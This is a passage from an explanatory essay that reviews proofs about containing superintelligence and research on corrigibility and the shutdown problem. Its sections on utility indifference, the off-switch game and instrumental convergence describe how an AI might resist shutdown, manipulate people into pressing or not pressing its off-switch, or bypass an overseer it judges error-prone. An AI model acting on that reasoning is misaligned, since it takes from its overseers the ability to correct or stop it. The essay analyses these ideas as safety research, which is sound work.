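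More recent attempts to do that have had mixed results. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted a model's general strength from its release date, then used that to predict its score on particular tests. They forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. The best published scores at that time were a little over 80%, so the forecast was slightly too high. But it covered only about a year, on an existing test with a known maximum score.

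In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data to check how often small models can be used to predict larger models' scores on particular tasks. They found a predictable pattern in only 39% of cases, and changes in the set-up that looked harmless could alter the pattern completely. So although a laboratory can often calculate its next model's loss before training, it usually has to build and test the model to find out what it can do.

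## Is there a proof that a smarter system cannot be predicted or contained?

A laboratory that can't forecast what its next model will be able to do could still inspect the finished model and decide whether it is safe to run. In several papers, researchers claim to have proved that no such inspection of a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any person, could be fully reliable. The proofs build on two theorems about computer programs, from 1936 and 1953, but they establish less than some of the researchers conclude.

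### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes running. It is often obvious whether a program will halt, but sometimes it is very hard to tell. For example, a program could check each even number from 4 upwards and halt if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, is that this program never halts. Running the program settles the question only if it halts, since a program that has run for a thousand years might still halt the next day.

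Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H's answer is that D halts, and it halts if H's answer is that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

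Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. Many instances can still be easy to answer.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result from halting to almost every property of a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, the property is undecidable. No method can determine for every program whether it ever outputs the word "attack", for example, or for every pair of programs whether they halt on the same inputs. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, which anyone can count.

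The proof in an appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) turns each question about whether a program halts into a question about how a program behaves. Let Q be a program that sometimes outputs "attack". For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I, discards the result, and then runs Q. If T halts, the new program behaves exactly like Q and sometimes outputs "attack". If T runs forever, the new program never reaches Q and outputs nothing. A method that could always tell whether a program sometimes outputs "attack" could therefore also tell whether T halts on I, which Turing proved no method can do in every case. The same construction works for any other property of behaviour, but if programs with no output have the property, Q must be a program that lacks it.

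### The proof about harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to dangerous AI. They imagine a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on the world in response. To contain R, people would need a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether running R on D would harm anyone. A controller would block the run if so and allow it otherwise. Alfonseca and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that someone has already defined harm precisely enough for a computer.

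The proof wraps an arbitrary program T and its input I in a program called HaltHarm, which has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first step does no harm, because T is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise never gets past step 1. Anyone with a working Harm function could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T halts on I. That would solve the halting problem, so no Harm function can be right about every program and every input.

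To extend this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could simulate any other program and could do at least one thing that harms people. They conclude that no program can solve the containment problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues use "containment" in a stricter sense than the everyday one. Their controller must stop R whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act in every other case. A computer in a sealed room whose output nobody reads would be contained in the ordinary sense, but it fails their definition because the room also blocks harmless actions. They called "such containment" impossible in principle in the preprint's abstract, but narrowed the claim to "total containment" in the abstract of the 2021 journal version.

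### Every program, or this one

Yampolskiy (2022) argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that people can't fully control advanced AI, but he points out that this proof works "only for arbitrary programs". Fox (2024) makes the same distinction about Rice's theorem in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program but leaves open whether someone can settle the matter for a particular one. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, a direct reply to the preprint, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge writes that people routinely predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code.

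Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers as an example. A busy beaver is a program that, starting from a blank tape, writes the most symbols before halting of any program its size. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it writes more than a given number of symbols. Even tiny programs are hard to analyse. The record holder among programs with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps, and one with six states runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴. When their preprint came out, about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, finished classifying all the five-state programs and proved that the record could not be beaten, though the general question remains undecidable.

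Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection about particular programs, so they assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program. Their proof applies even to a single fixed program if it runs whatever program it receives as input, because nobody can determine for every input whether the fixed program will do harm. But a system that can run any program doesn't have to run every program it is given, and CSER replies that engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary programs as subroutines.

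That restriction would hamper AI research, where agents spend much of their time writing and running new code. A time limit would hamper it less. If T takes longer than the age of the universe to halt, HaltHarm never hurts anybody, so people only need to know whether a program would do harm within a set period, such as the next hundred years of running. That question is decidable for a given program and input, because a computer can simulate the run up to the limit.

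The problem becomes decidable but remains difficult. Even a 125-character message, at eight bits per character, has about 10³⁰¹ possible versions, too many to try one by one. The simulation would also have to include the people and machines that the output might affect, and nobody has an accurate simulation of the world. These are serious obstacles to testing any AI system, and they don't depend on Turing's theorem.

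### Refusing some safe programs

A checker can avoid the limit set by Turing's theorem by leaving some programs undecided. Suppose it answers either "proved safe" or "not proved", and people run only the programs it has proved safe. It can be right every time it approves a program, as long as it also rejects some harmless ones. Ordinary programming tools already work this way. Many compilers reject any program in which a number might end up where a word belongs, including some in which that would never happen.

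A cautious checker, one that never approves an unsafe program, must reject infinitely many safe ones. If it wrongly rejected only a finite number, someone could add a list of those to it and get the perfect checker that can't exist. A checker that rejected everything would be perfectly safe but worthless, and Alfonseca and colleagues warn that complete isolation would similarly give up the enormous potential benefits of a superintelligence. Neither this argument nor their theorem shows how many useful programs a cautious checker would reject, which is an engineering question.

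### Systems built for proof

People can also write a program so that it can be mathematically proved to meet a specification. CSER notes that experts in formal verification, the branch of computer science that produces such proofs, often do this. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that this works for narrow tasks such as train scheduling. They think it can't work for a superintelligence, which would be written in a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. They add that people want such machines to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that the restrictions needed for a proof would make them useless for those problems.

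Their point about the language is weak, because people can also write easily verified programs in a general-purpose language. A better reply is that nobody writes today's AI systems line by line. Training determines the billions of numbers inside a network, and even its makers can't explain what most of those numbers do. Fox worries that models may have to become harder to interpret as they become more accurate, though he calls the evidence "qualitative at best". If he is right, builders would have to choose between a strong system and one they can verify.

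Yampolskiy agrees that AI safety researchers don't face an arbitrary machine, and he quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that "we would be toast" if they did. But he doubts that safety researchers will build the first AI with general, human-level intelligence. A leading machine learning conference draws more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, or 1%. Even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, he calculates, they have at most a 9% chance of getting there first, which leaves at least a 91% chance that the first such system is "an arbitrary AI".

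A conference headcount is poor evidence about which organisation will build a particular system, and the companies with the most capable models employ their own safety researchers. The calculation also uses "arbitrary" in two senses. A system whose makers ignored safety may well be dangerous, but it is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about it.

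Verification also has limits. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned that some of his code might contain bugs because he had proved it correct but never run it. A proof shows that a program matches its specification, but no one knows how to write a specification of harm. The computer running the program can also fail physically in ways the proof doesn't cover.

Yampolskiy quotes a warning that Löb's theorem may prevent an AI from proving that a new generation of AI is safe. The theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Suppose a self-improving AI, M1, will hand over to its successor, M2, only if it can prove that M2's reasoning is always sound. If M2 reasons with the same axioms, M1 would have to prove that its own axioms are sound, which it can't do. This rules out a blanket guarantee,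 but M1 or its engineers might still prove something narrower, such as that M2 never sends data outside a particular network.

### Machines that always halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues also start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can determine whether an arbitrary AI model's outputs always meet a given standard of alignment (doing what people want). They argue that developers should therefore build alignment into the architecture instead of adding it to a finished model. This includes ensuring that the system always stops after a finite number of steps.

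This is easy to do with a step counter that stops the program after a trillion steps. The system then can't run forever, and anyone with a fast enough computer can work out how it will respond to any one input.

But a program that halts can still do harm. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, HaltHarm does harm in exactly the cases where it halts. A program can do its damage in the first second and then stop on schedule, or it can start a second program that keeps running on another computer.

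Guaranteeing that programs halt doesn't make their behaviour over all inputs decidable either. For example, a program could receive a number n, run T on I for n steps, and output "attack" if T has halted by then and "hello" if it hasn't. This program always halts, but it outputs "attack" for some n if and only if T eventually halts, so no method can determine for every program of this kind whether it has a dangerous input. Limiting the length of inputs would remove this obstacle, because people could in principle check every input, though there would usually be far too many to check in practice. Melo and colleagues' proposal makes each run finite, which is useful, but people would still need another reason to believe that the system behaves well on inputs they haven't tried.

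### Is intelligence undecidable too?

Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence. Superintelligence is a non-trivial property, meaning that some programs have it and others don't. They conclude that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it is superintelligent. People might therefore not know when superintelligent machines had arrived.

Fox disputes this. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend entirely on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and he thinks intelligence also depends on speed. If ChatGPT had given the same answers but taken a year over each one, people might not have called it intelligent. If he is right about speed, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to intelligence. Fox concludes that nobody has proved whether intelligence is decidable, and that nobody can until someone defines it precisely.

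He is right about Rice's theorem, but requiring speed doesn't remove the undecidability. We can change a program that answers every question well and quickly so that, given a question n letters long, it first runs T on I for n steps. If T halts within those steps, the changed program outputs nonsense. Otherwise, it answers as before. The changed program is only slightly slower, and it answers questions of every length well only if T never halts. So if intelligence means giving good, fast answers to questions of any length, it is undecidable.

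But few people would use that definition. If T halts after 10²⁰ steps, the changed program fails only on questions at least 10²⁰ letters long. Nobody will ask such questions, so for its users the program is as intelligent as the original. A time horizon or an exam score can be a good measure of the systems people build without classifying every possible program correctly.

Fox makes a similar objection about containment. A program could write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give a harmless answer. Someone who read the memory before the secret was erased would learn it, so containment depends on how the program works as well as on what it outputs. He argues that Rice's theorem therefore doesn't settle the matter, and that containment may be decidable.

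But the HaltHarm proof doesn't need Rice's theorem, because it uses the halting problem directly, and it can be adapted to Fox's definition. If running T on I leaks nothing by itself, a program that does this and then prints a secret will leak the secret only if T halts. Fox himself expects containment to be undecidable. His reasons include role-playing games in which a person acting as the AI persuaded a human guard to let it out, but these games are evidence about persuasion and have no bearing on decidability.

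### Predicting a smarter agent

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues without using the halting problem that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its goals. If someone could, they could make the same decisions as the system, which would make them as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict it this way.

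The argument wrongly assumes that anyone who can reach the same decisions as a system must be as smart as it is. Turing remarked that a person with paper, pencil and eraser who strictly follows instructions is in effect a universal machine, able to carry out any program. Given enough time, a clerk could therefore work through a superintelligence's program by hand and reach all its decisions without understanding any of them. If the program needed a trillion operations for each word it wrote, a clerk doing one operation a second would take about 32,000 years per word.

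It is plausible that nobody can predict every action of a much smarter system unaided and fast enough to respond. The argument needs those limits on help and time because people can use computers, and a second copy of the system, given the same inputs and random numbers, would do exactly what the first one does. Tests of AI models rely on a rougher version of this, and they can mislead when the real inputs differ from the test inputs.

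Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict smarter systems better than chance. He discusses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. If you watch a grandmaster play a beginner, you may fail to predict most of the moves and still be almost certain who will win. Writers on AI safety call this Vingean uncertainty, after Vinge.

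Other predictions may be possible. In comments that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggests that people could forecast a lot about the distant future if they knew the values of those who build the first superintelligences. The physicist Michael Nielsen says the laws of physics would at least rule some things out. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some processes follow simpler, predictable rules at large scales, even though their details can only be computed step by step.

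Confidence that an AI will achieve its goal is reassuring when people share that goal, as Deep Blue's developers did when they built it to win at chess. If the goal conflicts with what people want, the same confidence is bad news, and people trying to stop the AI would still have to work out how it would succeed. Yampolskiy adds that in most real cases people may know the goal only vaguely or not at all.

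Chess is also unusual because both players know all its rules. A stronger player can surprise a weaker one only with legal moves. Elsewhere an AI might use facts that people haven't discovered, as someone from the twentieth century could have done in the tenth. How likely that is depends on how well people understand the subject. We understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no intelligence could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. We understand human psychology much less well, so a smarter system might find ways to influence people that nobody had thought to guard against.

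Even so, people don't always need to predict an opponent's moves to beat it. A good club chess player would probably beat a perfect player who had only a king and a pawn, however surprising the perfect player's moves were. Similarly, containment could rely on restricting what a system can reach rather than predicting what it will try. The proof of unpredictability doesn't settle whether real barriers are strong enough for that, which is a practical question.

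### Yampolskiy's case against control

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) covers more than prediction and containment. It defines the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. It distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
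|---|---|
| Explicit | stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder |
| Aligned | guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | waits for no order, and drives to the gym because it thinks the passenger would benefit from a workout |

He claims that none of the four can guarantee both safety and control. He argues against explicit control with a paradox in which a human orders the system to disobey. If the system obeys the order, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. He concludes that the system is out of control either way.

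The paradox shows that no system can follow every order that someone can put into words. Soldiers and office assistants can't either, but their superiors don't lose control of them whenever someone gives a contradictory order. A system could report that the order makes no sense and wait for another. If controllability means that people can reliably make a system do, or stop doing, what they decide, "Disobey!" is not a counterexample, because the person who says it hasn't decided on anything for the system to do.

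At the other extreme, delegated control gives up human control by definition. Yampolskiy illustrates the danger with Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown further together. He objects that after ten million rounds of such improvement, humanity might want things that people alive today would reject. An AI that acted on those wishes would be serving somebody else. This is a serious problem for that proposal, but it doesn't show that every way of delegating decisions must extrapolate people's wishes so far.

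Implicit and aligned control matter most in practice, and Yampolskiy offers no separate proof for them. He describes them as compromises between the extremes, each trading some safety for some control, and illustrates this with a graph in which control falls as the system becomes more capable. The graph shows the trade-off he expects and is not based on measurements.

Most of the rest of Yampolskiy's case is a collection of impossibility results from control theory, economics, physics, ethics and the study of voting. He warns readers that he has had to "cherry-pick quotes". He argues that controlling AI would require solving several problems known to be unsolvable. This isn't a proof, because he doesn't show that people would have to solve those particular problems exactly to control an AI.

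One of his examples comes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who pointed out that a regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect, because perfect success would leave it with no errors to respond to. An ordinary thermostat of this kind lets the room get slightly too cold before it turns on the heating, but that is good enough for nearly everyone. Similarly, Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can combine people's rankings of the options in a fully satisfactory way, but countries still hold elections and act on the results.

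Yampolskiy would reply that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's survival is at stake. He is right that even a tiny chance of extinction matters a great deal. Still, a one-in-a-million chance is much better than one in ten, and a proof that the risk can't be zero doesn't show how large it is. He also ends his earlier paper by urging people to strive for "Safer AI", which would make little sense if partial safety were worthless.

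Yampolskiy's argument also concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, and he leaves the cases in between for later work. If AI's growth levelled off between these extremes, his case for uncontrollability wouldn't apply directly.

Yampolskiy quotes a stronger argument about what people could do. Someone could take an AI that its makers have proved safe, remove the safety features and distribute copies that nobody can recall. The original proof would remain valid, but it would not protect anyone from the altered copies. A single such release would defeat any plan that depends on every AI in the world being safe, however well each laboratory controls its own systems.

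### What a proof of impossibility would need

Yampolskiy complains that nobody has proved the control problem solvable either, although a whole field assumes it is. Several people he quotes think the problem probably can be solved. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that people usually solve clean algorithmic problems within about ten years or prove them impossible. On that view, early failures to align AI systems are only weak evidence that no one ever will. Tobias Baumann, another writer on AI risk, puts the chance that advanced AI will do what its operators want at about 80%. He argues that designers can set an AI's goals and internal structure, which no employer can do with a human employee, and that only one of many possible approaches has to work. These are personal judgements, and Yampolskiy is right that none of them comes with a proof.

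Yudkowsky, who is himself very pessimistic, describes what an impossibility proof would have to show in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. It could show that no AI can rewrite itself many times while keeping its aims stable, with a low total chance of failure that people can know in advance. Or it could show that nobody can reliably direct those aims at the results its programmers intended. Both standards allow a small chance of failure, so proving that perfect certainty is impossible would not be enough. Yudkowsky also notes that "impossible" sometimes means that mathematicians have proved something can't happen, and sometimes only that the speaker can't see how. Most of the evidence about controlling AI so far supports the second meaning.

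Alfonseca and colleagues are also more cautious in places than their title suggests. They observe that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety. Nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people open apps all day with good reason for confidence. They say only that it "is not obvious" whether the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it comes from what a much more capable system might do, not from their theorem, which applies equally to the software on a phone.

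### Halting and growth

Whether a program halts has little to do with whether an AI's capability stops growing. A system can run forever after it stops improving, and a training program that halts every month can produce a better model each time.

Because of undecidability, no method can work out from the code of every possible self-improving program how capable it will become. Someone could write a program that first runs another program and starts to improve itself only if that other program halts, and no method can determine in every case whether a program halts. But a forecaster needs only an estimate, with a margin of error, for the systems that a few laboratories are actually building. Landauer's principle sets an upper bound on ordinary computing per joule, whatever the program's code. Forecasts so far are weak because records are short, measurements are noisy and limits are unknown,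 problems that better evidence could partly remedy.

Being unable to predict a smarter system's actions doesn't prevent such estimates either. People couldn't foresee Deep Blue's moves, but they could estimate its strength from its game results. Conversely, even if we knew the exact highest level AI will ever reach, we couldn't use that to predict what a system at that level would do.

None of the theorems prevents people from stopping a program. Cutting the power to a computer ends whatever is running on it, whether or not anyone can prove it would halt by itself. That works as long as somebody can still reach the switch and no copy is running elsewhere.

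## Would a very capable AI let itself be switched off?

A capable enough system might be able to keep people from reaching its off-switch. The shutdown problem is how to design a capable, goal-directed system that neither prevents nor provokes its being switched off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, listed five requirements that much of the later work starts from:

- The system shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
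- It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
- It doesn't press the button itself or get people to press it.
- Any successor or helper program it builds also obeys shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it does its ordinary work well.

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. This becomes a problem when a system can consider options like disabling its off switch or talking someone out of using it, which simple programs can't do.

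### Why a goal is a reason to stay on

Suppose a system earns a point for every parcel it delivers. It earns nothing once it is off, so it has a reason to stay on, even if it has no fear of death. The same is true of a system that proves theorems or designs drugs. This is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. Soares and colleagues apply it to changes of goal. A system that maximises one thing will do worse by its own measure if its programmers make it maximise another, so it has a reason to resist the change, even if it knows they intended the second goal all along.

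Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that resisting shutdown can help a system with one goal without being its best choice if it has many. If one of its goals is to respect people's wishes, resisting works against that goal. He adds that a global catastrophe would set back most goals, so many systems would have a reason to accept a shutdown that prevented one. Both points are right, but people may want to stop a system long before it threatens a catastrophe, for example to pause its training while they check it. A system that cared about people could still judge that pause to be a mistake.

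In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar tried to show formally that an AI is likely to resist being switched off. As Thorstad explains, they assume that training settles a system's goals only for situations that came up in it, and that every goal consistent with the training is equally likely. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those goals would lead the system to carry on. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because models generalise. A model that has learned to refuse one kind of theft, for example, will usually refuse a slightly different kind. His objection weakens the proof, but only experiments can settle how well models generalise to shutdown requests.

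### Rewarding shutdown

Soares and colleagues proved that rewarding the system for shutting down, an obvious remedy, goes wrong if the reward is too small or too large. Suppose a machine expects 10 points from its work if nobody presses the shutdown button, and gets 4 points for shutting down if somebody does. If the chance of a press is one half, it expects 7 points. A trick that used up 1 point but ruled out a press would raise its expected score to 9.

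If the designers raise the reward to 15, the machine's expected score is 12.5 points if it behaves normally and 15 if it makes sure somebody presses the button. A machine that can't reach the button might do something harmful to get people to press it.

A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the machine's prospects change. It would again have a reason to prevent the press if it won a lottery and could do far more with its time, and a reason to cause one if its work went badly.

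Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest accepting the second incentive and building systems whose final goal is to be shut down. If such a system found a way to escape control, it would switch itself off, which would warn people that it had become dangerously capable. They argue that the risk of manipulation isn't very serious. But a system with this goal would switch itself off at once if it could, so it can only be useful if it lacks an easy way to do so. It then has a reason to manipulate the people who can switch it off.

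### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A superintelligent AI would have only slight extra difficulty gaining control of the detonator or the person. He proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosion happens, so that it has no reason to interfere.

In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the machine scores U_N, the value of its ordinary work, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it scores U_S + f, where U_S rewards shutting down and f is a correction:

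f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

The correction, f, raises the machine's score for being shut down to the score it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. If its work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 4, f is 6. If the work becomes worth 1,000, f rises to 996. The expected score is the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the machine won't give up even a small part of its score to make a press more or less likely.

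Even with the correction, the machine still manipulates the button in an unexpected way. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the machine only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected score without a press is then 10, and the correction gives the machine 10 after a press too, so it builds the arm. In general, the machine gains by arranging its own shutdown after any bad news. If it had no arm, it might commit to doing damage in those cases so that people would press the button for it.

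Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve this. They are less hopeful about fixing a second flaw, which is that the machine won't give up anything to keep its successors obedient.

### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies machines that learn by trial and error. Suppose a warehouse robot expects 10 points for a delivery, but whenever it passes the loading bay, someone stops it and it gets nothing. Its estimate of that route's value falls, so it learns to avoid the bay or the person. A safely interruptible machine doesn't learn to prevent interruptions or to seek them. GreaterWrong's *Interruptibility* describes the remedy roughly as updating the machine after each interruption as if it had received the reward it expected.

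Some learning methods already behave like this. Q-learning judges a step by the best action the machine could take next, so its judgment doesn't change if an operator forces a worse one. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that followed, but Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change makes it safe too. They also proved that even an ideal learner with unlimited computing power can be made safely interruptible in deterministic environments.

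But this only prevents interruptions from distorting what the machine learns. Nayebi (2025) points out in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that neither interruptibility nor utility indifference ensures that the machine is honest or that its successors accept shutdown. Even if a language model has never been interrupted, it may be able to work out from text it was trained on that a shutdown would leave its task unfinished.

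### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a machine should be uncertain about what people want. In their model, a machine that aims to do what a person wants can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the machine believes the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0.

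A person who always judges correctly would allow the good action and block the bad one, so deferring would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The machine gains 2 points by leaving the switch alone. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of action it is, deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the person is less reliable than that, the machine expects to do better by bypassing them. The same threshold determines whether the machine has a reason to obey once the person has pressed the switch. If e is 10%, a press means there is only a 50% chance that the action is bad, but the machine should still stop because a bad action does twice as much harm as a good one does good. Above 18%, it should treat the press as a probable mistake and has no reason to obey.

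The threshold falls quickly as the machine becomes surer of itself:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Defers only if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 0.2% |

Growth in capability could therefore weaken an AI's deference in two ways. A more capable machine will often be surer of its judgement, and the people overseeing it will find its proposals harder to assess. An overseer who can't follow a proposal at all and decides by tossing a coin has an error rate of 50%, far above every threshold in the table.

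If the machine's confidence is justified, bypassing the person gives better results on average. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, Milli and colleagues showed that a machine with a good model of an imperfect person's preferences can serve them better than one that always obeys. But an overconfident machine makes the same calculation, and nothing in the game lets people tell the two machines apart. Suppose the overconfident machine is 99% sure its action is good when it should be only 90% sure, and the person errs 10% of the time. It acts at once, which is actually worth 7, although deferring would have been worth 7.9.

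Larger stakes, by contrast, make the machine more willing to defer. If a bad action costs 2,000 points and the machine is 99.9% sure of itself, it defers to anyone who errs less than about 17% of the time. The machine might therefore defer to ordinary people for longest where mistakes are worst, provided it recognises how bad they would be.

Studies of other versions of the game reach similar conclusions. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, solved it for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the person is fallible, a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Nayebi also cites a surprising result by Garber and colleagues that when each side sees something the other doesn't, giving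 the person more information can make the machine less willing to wait.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies people. The machine might be unsure whether to drug them with opiates or stimulants, and it would study the question. But it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people at all, because it would have no uncertainty about the goal itself. The machine in the off-switch game is uncertain about what the person truly prefers, because the modellers made satisfying those preferences its goal. Designers of a real machine would have to specify that goal correctly before they could rely on its uncertainty.

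### Thornley's theorem and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked what kind of preferences would make an agent leave its shutdown button alone. Thorstad sets out one of his theorems, in which an agent can prevent a press, press the button itself, or do neither. It rests on six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
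- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided among outcomes it ranks equally.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose later and working backwards.
- It cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when its shutdown button isn't pressed, it will reliably prevent the press, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will cause one. Only an agent with no preference between the two can be relied on to do neither.

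Thornley therefore proposes agents with incomplete preferences, which prefer one possible future to another only when both are the same length. Such an agent would rather collect three coins than two before a shutdown at noon, but has no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight, even if one of them comes with extra coins. An agent that ranked the two futures exactly equally would start to prefer midnight if someone added one coin to it. Incomplete preferences therefore avoid the lottery problem, where a change in the machine's prospects upsets the balance.

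Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents like this in small grid worlds in 2026. The agents collected coins and could press a button that made the game longer. They were rewarded for varying the length of their games while collecting as many coins as possible at each length, and they learned to do both almost perfectly.

Agents that choose at random between a short game and a long one ignore good reasons to keep going. If the short game has one coin and the long game has 100, such an agent collects 50.5 coins on average, while one that always lengthens the game collects 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness does not show this loss. The loss matters when people want a machine to keep itself running, such as a space probe that has to ration its power.

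Thorstad doubts that the theorem makes such a sacrifice necessary. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine might prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and a machine that cares about people's wishes would prefer not to disobey.

But the first of these reasons works only as long as the machine trusts the person's judgement more than its own, a condition that fails in the off-switch game. The second requires the machine to care about obedience for its own sake, which designers would have to instil reliably. Thorstad accepts that machines won't always do what people want, but argues that this falls well short of ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That is plausible for such warnings, but an order to pause because a committee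 wants another month to review some tests gives a machine much weaker evidence that it should stop.

### Proposals from 2025

Nayebi avoids the dependence on human judgement by ranking the machine's values. He first proves that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment where a machine can switch itself off, tamper with its own reward, or reach states that its reward wrongly rates as good. He then gives the machine five separate values, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch within reach, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Each value is weighted so heavily that those below it can't outweigh it.

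In the off-switch example, a weight of 100 on deference would be enough to make the AI wait for the person. Waiting then scores +100 and acting alone −100, a difference of 200. On the task itself, acting alone can outscore waiting by at most 9 points, even if the person is wrong every time, so the 18% threshold disappears.

The drawback is that the machine defers even to people who are always wrong. Nayebi proves that corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee any benefit to people. To guarantee a benefit, he also has to assume an overseer who switches the machine off whenever the evidence suggests that letting it continue would be worse.

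His theorem for tasks with many steps is much weaker in practice. It requires safety margins larger than anything the machine could gain or lose later. Together, its conditions imply that the machine must value a reward one step away less than a ninth as much as an immediate one. Even then, the theorem's upper bound on the chance of failure grows at least ninefold with each extra step. Failures could be far rarer than the bound, but after a few steps the bound gives little reassurance unless the machine has learned its values almost perfectly.

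*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes the reward instead. When a machine receives a shutdown signal, it estimates the reward it would get by refusing. It gets that amount whether it accepts or refuses, plus a bonus if it accepts, so accepting always brings a larger reward. It also counts only immediate rewards, so it has no reason to plan ahead to obtain the bonus. In a grid world where reaching the goal was worth 32 points and the bonus was 8, trained agents accepted shutdown 89% of the time in one version and 92% in another, and otherwise went on to the goal. In theory they should always have accepted, but training didn't quite produce that behaviour, even in a world this small.

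### Do language models resist shutdown?

Today's language models weren't built to any of these designs, so whether they accept shutdown is an empirical question.

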